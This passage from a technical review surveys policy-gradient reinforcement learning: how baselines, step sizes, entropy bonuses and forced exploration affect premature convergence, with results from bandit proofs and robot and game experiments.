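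A policy that is about to settle on the wrong arm might have probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The minimum-variance baseline is then about 0.5, so each pull of the wrong arm, which has a reward of 0.7, counts as a gain of 0.2, and its logit keeps rising at a steady rate. If the baseline is instead the policy's average reward, 0.696, the gain is only 0.004, and it shrinks further as the policy narrows.

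A baseline between 0.7 and 1 is safer still, because every sample then moves the policy the right way, as in Williams's example with fixed payoffs. Chung and colleagues proved that such a baseline leads to the best arm with probability 1 on this bandit, while the minimum-variance baseline can fail. However, choosing a baseline in this range requires knowing the two highest rewards.

They also tested a 10×10 grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the furthest room. Under the natural gradient, entropy fell faster with low baselines, and with the lowest one the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. Under the plain gradient, the same baseline shifts made little difference. When they scaled the shifts to the size of the advantages, higher baselines preserved more entropy, but returns were lower.

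The proof that an agent can get trapped permanently applies to natural gradients. For the plain gradient with two arms, the same paper proves convergence to the best arm whatever the baseline. With three arms, some plain-gradient runs with a low baseline still hadn't found the best arm when training ended, and that may be all that matters to a user.

### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, defined a committal rate to measure how fast a policy commits to an action that it keeps sampling. If the agent takes the same action a at every step, and 1 − π(a), the probability left for all other actions, shrinks like 1/t^κ, then the committal rate is κ. With positive rewards and no baseline, the rate is 1 for the plain softmax gradient and infinite for the natural gradient, because under the natural gradient the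 leftover probability shrinks exponentially.

The critical committal rate is 1. The chance of repeating an action forever is the product of π(a) over all the steps, which stays above zero only if the probabilities of choosing any other action have a finite sum. They do if they shrink like 1/t², but not if they shrink like 1/t. Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm is certain to reach the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior action. A low rate isn't enough, because an algorithm that never changes its policy has a rate of 0 and learns nothing.

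In the two-arm example with a step size of 0.1, after 100 consecutive pulls of the worse arm, the probability of choosing the better arm is 0.00002 under the natural gradient and 0.10 under the plain gradient. After 1,000 pulls, the probabilities are about 10⁻⁴⁴ and 0.01. But a rate of 1 still allows very long waits. If the agent's chance of trying something else at step t is 1/t, it can expect to do so only about seven times between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000.

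The same paper proves a trade-off, under mild conditions, for algorithms that have no outside information about which actions are good. Such an algorithm either is certain to reach the best policy but converges no faster than 1/t, or sometimes converges faster but also sometimes fails. Mei and colleagues suggest that this is why PPO and similar algorithms, which descend from the natural gradient, give such different results with different random seeds. That seems a stretch, because PPO normally subtracts an estimate of the average return as a baseline, and this changes the conclusion.

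*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the sampled natural gradient reaches the best policy with probability 1 when the baseline is the policy's true average reward. The gap to the best policy then shrinks like 1/t. The variance of the gradient estimates is unbounded with or without this baseline, so reduced noise can't explain the convergence. Instead, the baseline makes the updates less aggressive, as in the example where the gain was 0.004 rather than 0.2.

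For noisy rewards, the proof also needs a step size proportional to π(a), which cancels the division by π(a) in the update. That division gave the natural gradient its advantage for rare actions, so in this setting the step size needed for the guarantee also removes most of the speed.

### Plain gradients get there eventually

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that the plain sampled gradient converges to the best arm at a rate of 1/t with a constant step size, if the step is small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) removes that condition. With any constant step size, however large, the policy converges to the best arm with probability 1, provided no two arms have the same average reward. (*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this to some policies whose arms share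 parameters.)

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent pulls the best arm only finitely many times, so that arm's logit stays finite. Because the committal rate is 1, the agent can't repeat one arm forever, so it must pull at least two arms infinitely often. The worst of these gives less reward than the policy's average, so its logit can't keep rising. The ratio of its probability to the best arm's therefore stays bounded. But then the agent couldn't pull this arm infinitely often and the best arm only finitely often.

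This argument does not show how long convergence takes. The paper's experiment used four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, some noise and no baseline. It included ten runs of a million steps at each step size. The earlier theorem would have required a step size below about 0.00007.

| Step size | Runs still stuck after a million steps | Remaining gap in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
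| 1 | 0 of 10 | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 0 of 10 | 10⁻⁶ or less |
| 100 | 1 of 10 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 3 of 10 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |

Large steps therefore make the agent converge faster, but also make it more likely to get stuck first. *Small steps no more* leaves open why large steps lengthen the plateaus, but a single update can cause one. Suppose the agent starts with equal probabilities for all arms and a step size of 100, and first pulls the second-best arm, which happens to give a reward of 0.15. That arm's logit is now 15 higher than each of the others, and the agent will need about a million more steps to try another arm.

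Other researchers have studied regret, the standard measure of how much total reward an agent loses compared with pulling the best arm every time. For two arms, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, found a sharp threshold for the step size, which scales with the reward gap Δ. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps below this threshold, but above it can grow as a power of the number of steps on some bandits. Staying below the threshold requires knowing or estimating Δ.

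With more arms, the limit can be much stricter. Lattimore (*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, 2026) studied a bandit with two good arms that differ by a small Δ and many others that are worse by 1. The agent quickly abandons the bad arms, and the probabilities of both good ones rise. While the agent still plays bad arms, the more probable good arm is reinforced more, so a lead that arose by chance keeps growing. By the time the agent has abandoned the bad arms, one good arm has nearly all the probability, and it may be the worse of the two.

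Unless the step size is at most of the order of Δ², this mistake has a fixed chance of lasting for the whole run. Reducing Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the largest permitted step 100 times smaller. The proof uses a continuous-time approximation, but simulations of the ordinary algorithm with Δ = 0.002 show the same behaviour. A follow-up paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026), proves that the ordinary algorithm has logarithmic regret if the step size is below a limit that is again roughly proportional to the square of the smallest gap.

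On a one-state task, a uniform initial policy rules out such a trap when gradients are exact, but not when they are estimated from samples. In this example, however, the agent loses only Δ per step, and a reward curve that levels off 0.002 below the optimum is easy to mistake for success.

### Step size and collapse in larger tasks

Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, looked for the same effect in tasks with many states. In the main task, an agent moves around a square with a nearby goal worth 1 and a distant goal worth 10, and loses 0.01 with each step. They trained REINFORCE agents with 800 random step sizes between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁴, for up to 100,000 episodes each, and recorded how long each agent took to find a near-optimal policy.

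Step sizes below the best one made learning slow but usually successful. With larger steps, training times rose steeply and many runs never found a good policy. The best step size was at or slightly past the point where these problems began, so someone who tunes for speed is likely to choose a setting that sometimes fails.

Large steps can also overshoot and make the policy worse, but Jordan and colleagues argue that this wasn't the main problem. Returns dropped temporarily in both successful and failed runs, and the policy could recover as long as its entropy stayed high. Larger steps made entropy fall faster, and the runs that took a long time all had low entropy and flat returns.

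This fits the premature determinism explanation well, but it is a correlation. An agent that has settled on the nearby goal will have low entropy regardless of why it settled there. A stronger test would keep the large step size and use some other means to keep entropy high.

Their PPO runs come close to such a test. They tried entropy coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, with at least 500 runs each, and the cliff was still there. They describe the results as very similar to REINFORCE's apart from the final entropy. But the bonuses were small. With nine possible moves, a coefficient of 0.01 adds at most 0.022 per step, in a task where the goals differ by 9. The experiment suggests that common coefficients don't make a large step size safe, but it doesn't rule out that a larger bonus would.

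On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, PPO's action spread also shrank as the step size rose past its best value. At the highest step sizes, the spread grew again while returns fell, which Jordan and colleagues attributed to divergence. Some neural-network policies in the square world also failed with small steps, and the researchers could only guess why. They therefore have fairly little evidence, at least outside simple tasks, for their conclusion that the cliff is common across policy-gradient methods.

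They also point out that limiting each update so that the policy never gets worse doesn't prevent lock-in. An algorithm with this limit would let the agent switch to always taking an action that is slightly better than average, because that is an improvement, but the agent would then stop exploring.

### What an entropy bonus adds when gradients are noisy

An entropy bonus has an advantage with sampled gradients that it doesn't have with exact ones. PPO and A3C compute the entropy gradient directly from the policy's probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which actions the agent took. Even when a batch doesn't include the better action, the entropy term still weakly pushes the policy back towards trying it.

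The entropy bonus also changes the worst case for natural gradients. In the two-arm example with a baseline of −1, each pull of the worse arm moves θ, the difference between the logits, by about −α. The natural gradient of the bonus moves θ by −αβθ, which grows as θ becomes more negative. The two cancel near θ = −1/β, so the better arm's probability can no longer go to zero and the agent is certain to try it again eventually. But the wait can be very long if the bonus is small. With β = 0.1, that probability can fall to 0.000045, and the agent then takes about 22,000 steps on average to try the better arm again. With β = 0.5, it takes about ten.

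*Beyond Exact Gradients* gives the main guarantee for plain gradients with entropy counted over the whole return. The extra reward for a rare action, −β ln π(a), has no upper limit, but the variance stays bounded because the agent seldom takes such an action. At a probability of 0.001 and β = 1, the squared bonus is 48 and contributes only about 0.05 to the average, while the natural gradient's factor of 1/π(a), also squared, contributes 1,000.

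The flat part of the objective is a harder problem. When the gradient is estimated from samples, noise can outweigh the tiny gradient near a corner and push the policy closer to that corner, so the bonus no longer guarantees every action a minimum probability. The algorithm in *Beyond Exact Gradients* therefore starts with very large batches, which make the gradient estimate reliable even where the gradient is small, and switches to smaller batches once the policy is near the optimum of the regularised objective. The total number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε takes about four times as many samples.

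That rate omits enormous constants. For two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, equal starting probabilities, a large bonus of β = 1 and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the number of updates the theorem requires in the first phase has more than 5,000 digits. In practice the algorithm would surely need far fewer, and the paper notes that its bounds may not be tight. The theorem shows that sampled learning with an entropy bonus can succeed, but it is no evidence that the bonus shortens a plateau. It also has little bearing on ordinary training, where batches are limited and there is no switch between phases.

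### Forced exploration and repeated runs

Another remedy is to train one policy while choosing actions with another. The agent samples its actions from a more random policy μ, and the update divides by μ(a) instead of π(a). This correction, called importance sampling, keeps the average gradient correct. If there are two arms and the agent acts at random 10% of the time, μ(a) is never below 0.05, so no update can exceed 20α(r − b). The single pull that shifted the logits by 10 in the earlier example would shift them by less than 2.

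Chung and colleagues proved that natural gradients then converge to the best arm with any bounded baseline. The agent can act less randomly as training goes on, as long as the lowest probability of sampling any arm falls more slowly than 1/√t. Unlike a fixed entropy bonus, this does not permanently worsen the learned policy, which can become fully deterministic while the agent keeps exploring.

The drawback is that random actions make long tasks fail more often. If each step has a 5% chance of a wrong random action and success takes 20 correct steps in a row, only 36% of attempts succeed even with a perfect policy. Importance sampling is also known to be unstable over many steps. It greatly reduces the noise near the corners, where lock-in happens, but can increase the noise near an even policy.

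Subtracting the average return requires almost no extra work by comparison, and most algorithms already do it. It protects less well in practice than in the proof because the agent has to estimate the average, and an estimate that is too low brings back committal behaviour. Using smaller steps is also simple, but the safe size depends on reward gaps that the user doesn't know, and smaller steps slow down every run even though only a few would have failed without them.

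A cruder option is to accept that some runs will fail and train several times. Mei and colleagues proved that the best of a few independent natural-gradient runs converges quickly with high probability, and that the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the permitted failure rate. If 22% of runs fail, as in the two-arm example with the largest step, all runs in a set of five will fail about once in 2,000 tries. More runs help only when failure is due to chance, not when the task leads every run to the same inferior policy.

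## Tests of the entropy bonus on games and control tasks (2019–2026)

The proofs and small examples suggest that an entropy bonus helps most when a policy already strongly favours some actions, but they don't show how often that happens in ordinary training. A clean test trains the same algorithm twice, with the same settings except that β is zero in one run. Several studies have done this for simulated robots, but most report only final or average returns, so it is often unclear whether a run without the bonus stopped improving early or only ended with a lower return.

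### Four algorithms on nine robot tasks

*Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the entropy bonus with several other regularisers, including L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared network weights. The L2 penalty is essentially the 1989 decay term applied to a whole network.

The experiments used nine simulated robot tasks, three easy (Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah) and six hard (Ant and five humanoid tasks). The four algorithms were PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC), A2C and TRPO. A2C is a version of A3C in which the parallel copies update the network together, and TRPO is a predecessor of PPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. SAC already counts entropy as reward, so the bonus tested with it was an additional one. Each combination had five random seeds.

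A regulariser counted as an improvement if its mean return minus one standard deviation was above the mean return without regularisation. The return also had to reach a minimum level for the task.

| Algorithm | Tasks improved by the entropy bonus | Tasks improved by L2 |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| TRPO | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| PPO | 2 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SAC | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 16 of 36 | 19 of 36 |

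The bonus helped in 14 of the 24 hard cases and 2 of the 12 easy ones. It helped A2C on all six hard tasks. A2C may get stuck on a poor policy more easily because it has neither PPO's clipping nor TRPO's limit on policy changes, but that is a guess.

The criterion is lenient, because with five seeds and equal noise, a bonus that did nothing would still count as an improvement about one time in ten. Liu and colleagues also tuned the strength of each regulariser, which gives it an advantage over the untuned baseline. This probably explains why the bonus never counted as harmful when the criterion was reversed, since tuning can always make the coefficient small. PPO's 2 out of 9 is therefore weak evidence of any benefit, but A2C's 7 out of 9 is hard to dismiss.

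PPO on the MuJoCo Humanoid is the most informative single case, because Liu and colleagues also report the policy's entropy:

| Regulariser | Return | Policy entropy (nats) | Size of the policy's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,485 | −10.3 | 30.7 |
| Entropy bonus | 3,805 | 4.5 | 31.0 |
| L2 | 8,148 | 8.1 | 8.7 |

Humanoid has 17 action dimensions, so these entropies correspond to typical standard deviations of about 0.13, 0.31 and 0.39. Premature determinism was probably not the main obstacle in the run without a regulariser, although its policy was narrow and its return was less than half what the same algorithm could reach. The entropy bonus more than doubled the policy's spread but raised the return by only 9%, which is within the variation between seeds. Liu and colleagues suspect that smaller weights make the network easier to optimise and less prone to overfitting.

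A repeat of the comparison covered five tasks, with five randomly chosen sets of hyperparameters for each algorithm. Each method's score was the number of standard deviations by which its return lay above or below the average for all methods. For PPO, the entropy bonus and no regularisation both scored −0.03, and L2 regularisation scored 0.72. For A2C, the scores were 0.48 with the bonus, 0.17 without regularisation and 0.52 with L2. The bonus still improved A2C's score but not PPO's, and L2 now did about as well as the bonus on A2C.

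### PPO with careful initialisation

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about PPO in a much larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* They trained more than 250,000 agents on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, varying over 50 design choices. They tried entropy regularisation as a bonus with a fixed weight and as a constraint with an automatically adjusted weight. They also tried several penalties for moving too far from an earlier policy or from a standard normal distribution.

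None of these helped significantly on four of the five tasks. On HalfCheetah, all the constraints helped, especially the entropy constraint, but the gain hardly depended on how much entropy it required. Andrychowicz and colleagues concluded that the gain came from the penalty's high initial strength, before automatic adjustment reduced it, and not from the constraint itself.

They suggest two reasons for the lack of benefit elsewhere. PPO already keeps each update close to the previous policy, which makes the penalties on policy changes redundant, and careful initialisation may already guarantee enough exploration without an entropy bonus. They recommend making the weights in the policy's last layer 100 times smaller, so that the first actions centre on zero whatever the agent observes, and starting with a fairly small standard deviation. Shrinking those weights alone improved performance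 on Humanoid by 66%. An initial standard deviation of 0.5 worked best on every task except Hopper, where larger values did better.

On most tasks, a policy that started with less randomness learned better, which is hard to explain if the initialisation effect comes simply from more exploration. The agent may mainly need to avoid starting with a strong preference for particular actions. This would fit the exact-gradient results, in which an even start removed the plateau on one-state tasks. But Andrychowicz and colleagues didn't test whether the bonus becomes useful again with a bad initialisation, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

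The study's scoring method detects slow learning well but occasional failures poorly. Each agent's score is its average return over the whole of training, so an early plateau lowers it. But the study took the median of three seeds for each configuration and compared the top 5% of configurations. If 22% of runs got stuck, as in the worst two-arm example from the previous section, the median of three runs would be a stuck one only 12% of the time, so a bonus that rescued those runs would barely change the reported result. The study shows that a well-tuned PPO agent doesn't need the bonus for good typical performance on these tasks, at least within one or two million steps, but it provides less evidence about reliability.

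HalfCheetah also makes it harder to predict where entropy will help. In the fixed-spread experiments of Ahmed and colleagues, a wider policy raised the final reward on Hopper and Walker2d but not on HalfCheetah, whereas here the pattern is almost reversed.

### Robot arms that learn one task after another

In theory, an entropy bonus should help when the task changes, because a policy that has narrowed on one task starts the next already favouring some actions over others. Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024), in *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms from the Meta-World benchmark on sequences of ten tasks, such as closing a door and then pushing a button, with a million steps for each. They used RPO, a variant of PPO that already adds random noise to the policy's mean.

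Some entropy regularisation improved the learning curves, but larger coefficients made them much worse. The improvement must have been small, because the same paper's summary of these experiments reports no significant benefit. The main runs used a coefficient of zero.

Agents that performed better tended to have higher entropy. Chung and colleagues suspect that the better performance was partly the cause of the higher entropy. A policy is usually still random in states it has rarely visited, and a better agent reaches more of those states, so its average entropy rises. If they are right, a plot in which entropy and reward fall together is weak evidence that low entropy caused the low reward.

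The paper's own method, Parseval regularisation, helped much more. It keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular, so that neurons in the same layer respond to different features. As with L2 on Humanoid, regularising the network's weights helped more than regularising its action probabilities.

### Entropy before and after the action limits

Real motors and muscles have limits, but a Gaussian policy can produce any number. A common solution is to draw a number u from the Gaussian and pass it through the tanh function, which squeezes it to between −1 and 1. PPO's bonus then usually rewards the entropy of u, not of the action the robot executes. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, showed that rewarding one entropy or the other can lead to very different policies.

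A bonus on the entropy of u widens the policy with constant force and ignores the mean μ. In each dimension, the entropy of the executed action has the gradients

with respect to μ: −2 E[tanh u]

with respect to ln σ: 1 − 2σ² E[1 − tanh² u].

The first of these pulls the mean back towards the middle of the range. The second changes sign once the Gaussian is wide enough. When the mean is zero, the entropy of the executed actions peaks at a standard deviation of about 0.9. Widening the Gaussian further pushes more samples up against the limits, so the executed actions become less varied.

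He and colleagues trained PPO with each version of the bonus and with none, using a coefficient of 0.001 and three seeds. They trained for 145 million steps on MyoLeg, where a pair of simulated legs with 80 muscles imitates a recorded walk, and for 3 million steps on Dog-Stand, where a simulated dog with 38 controls has to stand. In the table, a command counts as near a limit if it lies in the top or bottom 5% of its range.

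| Task | Entropy bonus | Typical standard deviation of u | Commands near a limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyoLeg | On u | 2.42 | 71% | 13,829 |
| MyoLeg | None | 0.50 | 30% | 16,011 |
| MyoLeg | On the executed action | 0.56 | 19% | 15,539 |
| Dog-Stand | On u | 0.85 | 46% | 471 |
| Dog-Stand | None | 0.27 | 24% | 464 |
| Dog-Stand | On the executed action | 0.40 | 5% | 594 |

On MyoLeg, training without a bonus gave the highest return in all three seeds. Those agents reached 94% of the 17,000 per episode that the reward formula allows, so premature determinism can't have reduced their return by much. The usual bonus lowered the return by 14%. It also didn't produce the wide variety of actions it is meant to encourage, since the policy sent 71% of its commands to the extremes.

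On Dog-Stand, the bonus on executed actions raised the return by 28%, while the usual bonus made almost no difference. He and colleagues tested whether the better version helped simply by keeping the means away from the limits. They penalised large means directly, with no entropy bonus. One such penalty produced nearly the same means as the better version but a standard deviation of only 0.22, and the return was 465. Centred means alone therefore weren't enough. The extra spread may have mattered, although the policy with the most spread did no better than the one with no bonus. Because they used only three seeds, they treat the differences in return as descriptive and don't claim that either version is generally better.

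Switching off the action noise on MyoLeg unexpectedly lowered the return, from 16,011 to 9,154 without a bonus and from 13,829 to 899 with the usual bonus. The policies had come to depend on their own noise, so their means weren't good policies by themselves. In the earlier example of a rippled hill, by contrast, the policy's mean was the best action and the noise only lowered the score.

### Games with discrete actions

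Most of the theory concerns softmax policies, so tasks with discrete actions test it most closely. Liu and colleagues tried their regularisers on randomly selected Atari games and describe the results as mostly similar to those on the robots.

*Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation* (Choe and Kim, 2025) reports results for 16 games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates a new layout for each level. The PPO agents trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then played 100 unseen levels, with ten seeds per setting. Choe and Kim used entropy coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 but not zero, so the comparison shows only the effect of a larger bonus.

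The larger coefficient gave a higher average score in 13 of the 16 games. The mean normalised score rose from 0.38 to 0.42, which is well within the uncertainty. In two games the smaller coefficient also made results much less consistent. On BossFight, the average was 7.6 ± 0.8 (95% confidence interval) at the larger coefficient and 5.2 ± 3.3 at the smaller one. CoinRun had a similar pattern, with intervals of ±0.2 and ±2.5. Such wide intervals would arise if a few runs failed badly while the rest succeeded, which is how premature determinism tends to appear, but the averages alone can't confirm that this happened.

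Choe and Kim also split the continuous actions of four MuJoCo tasks into discrete steps and searched for PPO's best entropy coefficient on each. It was 0.01 on Ant and Walker2d, 0.0001 on Humanoid and zero on HalfCheetah. Yet HalfCheetah was the only task where Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that an entropy constraint helped. The benefit therefore depends on the algorithm and how it represents actions, as well as on the task.

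They focused on the second form of entropy regularisation, which has the side effect of favouring long episodes. They showed how severe this can be in a small grid where the shortest route to the goal takes 10 steps. When they simply added entropy to PPO's reward, the agent took 10.03 steps on average at β = 0.002, with almost no variety in its routes. At β = 0.003 it took 148 steps, so hardly any setting of β gave varied routes without very long episodes.

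The EAPO method estimates future reward and future entropy separately and discounts entropy more steeply than reward. With a discount factor of 0.8, entropy ten steps ahead counts for 11% of its value, compared with 90% at a factor of 0.99. Steeper discounting reduces what the agent gains by delaying. In the small grid, with a factor of 0.9, the agent took 10.1 to 11.8 steps with entropy coefficients from 0.002 to 0.004.

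On Procgen, EAPO's best setting scored 0.54, against 0.42 for PPO with its usual bonus. Some of this gain came from better generalisation rather than faster learning. Within EAPO, a larger β gave similar or worse results on the training levels but better results on unseen ones. Gains on the MuJoCo tasks were modest.

The largest difference was on DoorKey, a MiniGrid task in which the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal before it gets any reward. EAPO solved it in all ten runs within 5 million frames, while PPO with its usual bonus solved it in three. This is clear evidence that the usual bonus doesn't prevent plateaus on tasks with rare rewards. But Choe and Kim found both methods were very sensitive to their other settings, and EAPO's entropy coefficient here was only 0.00001. They suggest that EAPO works because it underestimates the entropy of routes the agent has already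 taken, which accidentally favours new ones.

### When entropy as reward favours the wrong policy

When entropy counts as reward, the policy with the highest total of reward and entropy can be a bad one, and steeper discounting can't fix this. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, built tasks where this happens. The agent fails on them even if it optimises its objective perfectly.

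The smallest example has two decisions. The first action, between −1 and 1, leads to a good state if it is below 0 and to a bad state otherwise. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best policy goes to the good state and then chooses an action between −0.1 and 0.1.

With β = 1, the entropy bonus reverses the ranking of the two states. The entropy of a uniform choice over an interval is the logarithm of the interval's width. In the good state, the agent can spread its actions over a width of only 0.2, so reward plus entropy is 1 + ln 0.2, or −0.61. In the bad state, it can use the full width of 2, which gives −1 + ln 2, or −0.31. SAC accordingly learned to go to the bad state, while PPO without an entropy bonus learned to go to the good one.

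The ranking in this example reverses only with a large coefficient, when β exceeds 2/ln 10, or about 0.87. At β = 0.2, the totals are 0.68 and −0.86, and the agent chooses correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove that a failing version exists for any β, but if the only change is to raise the bad state's reward, a smaller β also limits how much reward the agent can lose by choosing wrongly. At β = 0.2, the bad state's reward would have to be at least 0.54 for the agent to choose it, so the agent would lose at most 0.46.

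The general construction inserts a new state between a chosen state s and each state that can follow it. In the inserted state, one range of actions leads on to the original next state and another range ends the episode. If the two ranges have widths w₁ and w₂ and values Q₁ and Q₂, the inserted state's value including entropy is

β ln(w₁e^(Q₁/β) + w₂e^(Q₂/β)).

By choosing the widths and the final reward, Zhang and colleagues can give this expression any value. They can therefore make any policy at s optimal for an agent that counts entropy, while a small extra reward keeps the best policy in the original task unchanged. If they do this at every state, the agent gets the same return as the worst policy in the original task.

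This result shows what can happen, and it relies on continuous actions, where a policy confined to an extremely narrow range has extremely negative entropy. With a finite number of actions, the bound from Cen and colleagues still limits the loss.

PPO's usual bonus ignores entropy at later states, so the counterexample doesn't apply to it directly. But the bonus can still cause trouble by making the agent's actions less precise. In the good state, a policy has to hit the narrow interval more than 90% of the time to do better than −1. A Gaussian policy centred on zero does this only if its standard deviation is below about 0.06, and for any wider policy the bad state is the better choice.

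### Evidence from vehicles, drones and walking robots

Zhang and colleagues then compared SAC at β = 0.2 with PPO without a bonus on six control tasks. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a track, flying a realistic quadrotor and walking with a small four-legged robot. SAC did better on Hopper, on swinging up a two-link arm and on getting round a wall. SAC could fly the quadrotor when the researchers simplified its dynamics, which suggests that it struggled with the realistic version because that version requires precise control.

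The two algorithms differ in many ways besides entropy, so this comparison proves little on its own. A modified SAC provides a better test. It learns two estimates of each action's value, one with future entropy and one without, and does not use the entropy version in states where the two differ greatly.

| Task | SAC, β = 0.2 | SAC, β tuned automatically | SAC, entropy values ignored where misleading |
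|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | −2,004 ± 868 | −1,552 ± 637 | −1,250 ± 725 |
| Quadrotor | −475 ± 245 | −667 ± 233 | −248 ± 45 |
| Hopper | 3,484 ± 324 | 2,572 ± 901 | 3,285 ± 958 |

On the quadrotor, the modification roughly halved the shortfall and made the results far more consistent. It also seemed to help on the vehicle, but the results with and without it overlapped considerably. Automatic tuning helped in one case and hurt in the other two, perhaps because it applies a single coefficient to every state. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the modified version isn't a practical algorithm, because reliably comparing the two sets of values is unrealistic with many action dimensions.

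The clearest documented case of premature determinism in these studies comes from the wall task. The agent starts at (0, 0), the goal is at (3, 0), and a wall at x = 2 runs from y = −2 to y = 2. The agent earns reward for getting closer to the goal, plus 500 for reaching it, and loses 200 if it hits the wall. A step to (1.9, 0), just short of the wall, brings it 1.9 closer, while a step to (2, 2.1), past the wall's upper end, brings it only about 0.7 closer but leaves the goal one step away.

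PPO without a bonus settled in front of the wall. Training snapshots show that its mean stayed there while its standard deviation shrank, until it almost never sampled actions that led around the wall. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation also shrank early on the two-link arm. They didn't run PPO with a bonus on either task, so their results don't show whether a bonus would fix the problem. SAC's success suggests that it might, but SAC also learns from stored experience, which may explain the success instead.

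### Hard limits and other kinds of bonus

A different approach is to constrain the policy so that it cannot narrow too soon. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, argue that an entropy coefficient controls the policy's spread only indirectly, and that the right value depends on the size of the rewards, the number of action dimensions and the task's local optima. SAC's fixed entropy target may be too low for early exploration or too high for precise control later.

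Their method, GAGE, sets a minimum standard deviation that falls as performance improves:

σ_min = σ₀(1 − g),

where g is the agent's current return as a fraction of the best achievable return. An agent stuck at 30% of what is possible can't narrow below 0.7σ₀, however strongly the reward gradient pushes it. This closely resembles Gullapalli's rule of 1990, which made the spread proportional to 1 minus the reward.

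For discrete actions, GAGE limits the gap D between the largest and smallest logits. With K actions, no probability can then be lower than

e^(−D)/(e^(−D) + K − 1).

For four actions and D = 3, the minimum is 1.6%. GAGE raises D towards about 15 as the agent approaches its goal, which lowers the minimum to one in ten million. This minimum doesn't depend on the size of the rewards or of the errors in their estimates, unlike the protection from an entropy bonus.

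Yan and colleagues tested GAGE on simulated four-legged robots and humanoids with dense rewards, which arrive at nearly every step. They report that it learned faster and more stably than strong baselines, and that its final performance was as good or better. Earlier work had found that policies with discretised actions beat Gaussian ones on many robot tasks, and Yan and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to Gaussian policies narrowing too soon.

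The obvious weakness is that someone has to know the best achievable return. Yan and colleagues point out that the task specification often gives the maximum for the part of the reward that reflects the actual goal, and that otherwise one can estimate it from the agent's best attempts so far. Estimating it this way seems risky for early plateaus. If the agent is on a plateau and has never achieved a higher return, g is close to 1 and the limit disappears just when it is needed.

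Some methods reward something other than varied actions, because a car that jitters randomly on a valley floor has high action entropy but visits only a few positions. Bolland and colleagues compare such bonuses by two criteria: the new objective should have only one peak, and the policy at that peak should earn close to the best return. They use a theorem from 1999 to show that no bonus can both remove false peaks and guarantee exactly the best return in every task, because a bonus that never moves the optimum leaves the objective unchanged.

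In Bolland and colleagues' two-valley example, the bonus for varied positions met both criteria at only one of the three weights they tried. At ten times that weight, the return fell from 71.7 to 68.6. The action-entropy bonus didn't meet both criteria at any weight. The researchers therefore describe such bonuses as heuristics that nobody should rely on exclusively.

A third kind of bonus rewards the agent for actions whose results its model of the environment predicts badly. Unlike an action-entropy bonus, it directly targets what the agent doesn't know. According to Yan and colleagues, such methods work well on sparse-reward tasks like MiniGrid, but it isn't clear whether they help on tasks that involve complex robots and strong local optima.

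### Early plateaus and lower endings, task by task

The table's last column separates runs that visibly got stuck from runs that only finished with a lower score. Calling a run an early plateau requires learning curves, policy snapshots or evidence that the same algorithm could have done much better.

| Task and algorithm | Effect of the entropy bonus | Run without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Six hard robot tasks, A2C (Liu and colleagues) | Improved all six | Never reached a reasonable solution on Ant; ended lower on the others |
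| Humanoid, PPO (Liu and colleagues) | Return up 9%, within the noise | Stuck with a narrow policy at under half the return that L2 reached |
| Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, PPO (Andrychowicz and colleagues) | No significant effect | No sign of a plateau in typical runs |
| HalfCheetah, PPO (Andrychowicz and colleagues) | An entropy constraint helped | Lower average over training; could be slow learning or a plateau |
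| Meta-World, RPO (Chung and colleagues, 2024) | A little helped, more hurt | Slightly lower at most |
| MyoLeg, PPO (He and colleagues) | Return down 14% or 3%, depending on the version | Ended highest, at 94% of the maximum |
| Dog-Stand, PPO (He and colleagues) | Return up 1% or 28%, depending on the version | Ended lower than with the better version; timing unclear |
| HalfCheetah with discretised actions, PPO (Choe and Kim) | None of the coefficients beat zero | Ended highest |
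| Procgen, PPO (Choe and Kim) | A tenfold larger bonus raised the score from 0.38 to 0.42 | Not tested |
| DoorKey, PPO (Choe and Kim) | Seven of ten runs failed despite the bonus | Not tested |
| Wall task, PPO (Zhang and colleagues) | Not tested | Clear early plateau, with a shrinking standard deviation |

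## Entropy collapse in language models trained by reinforcement learning (from 2025)

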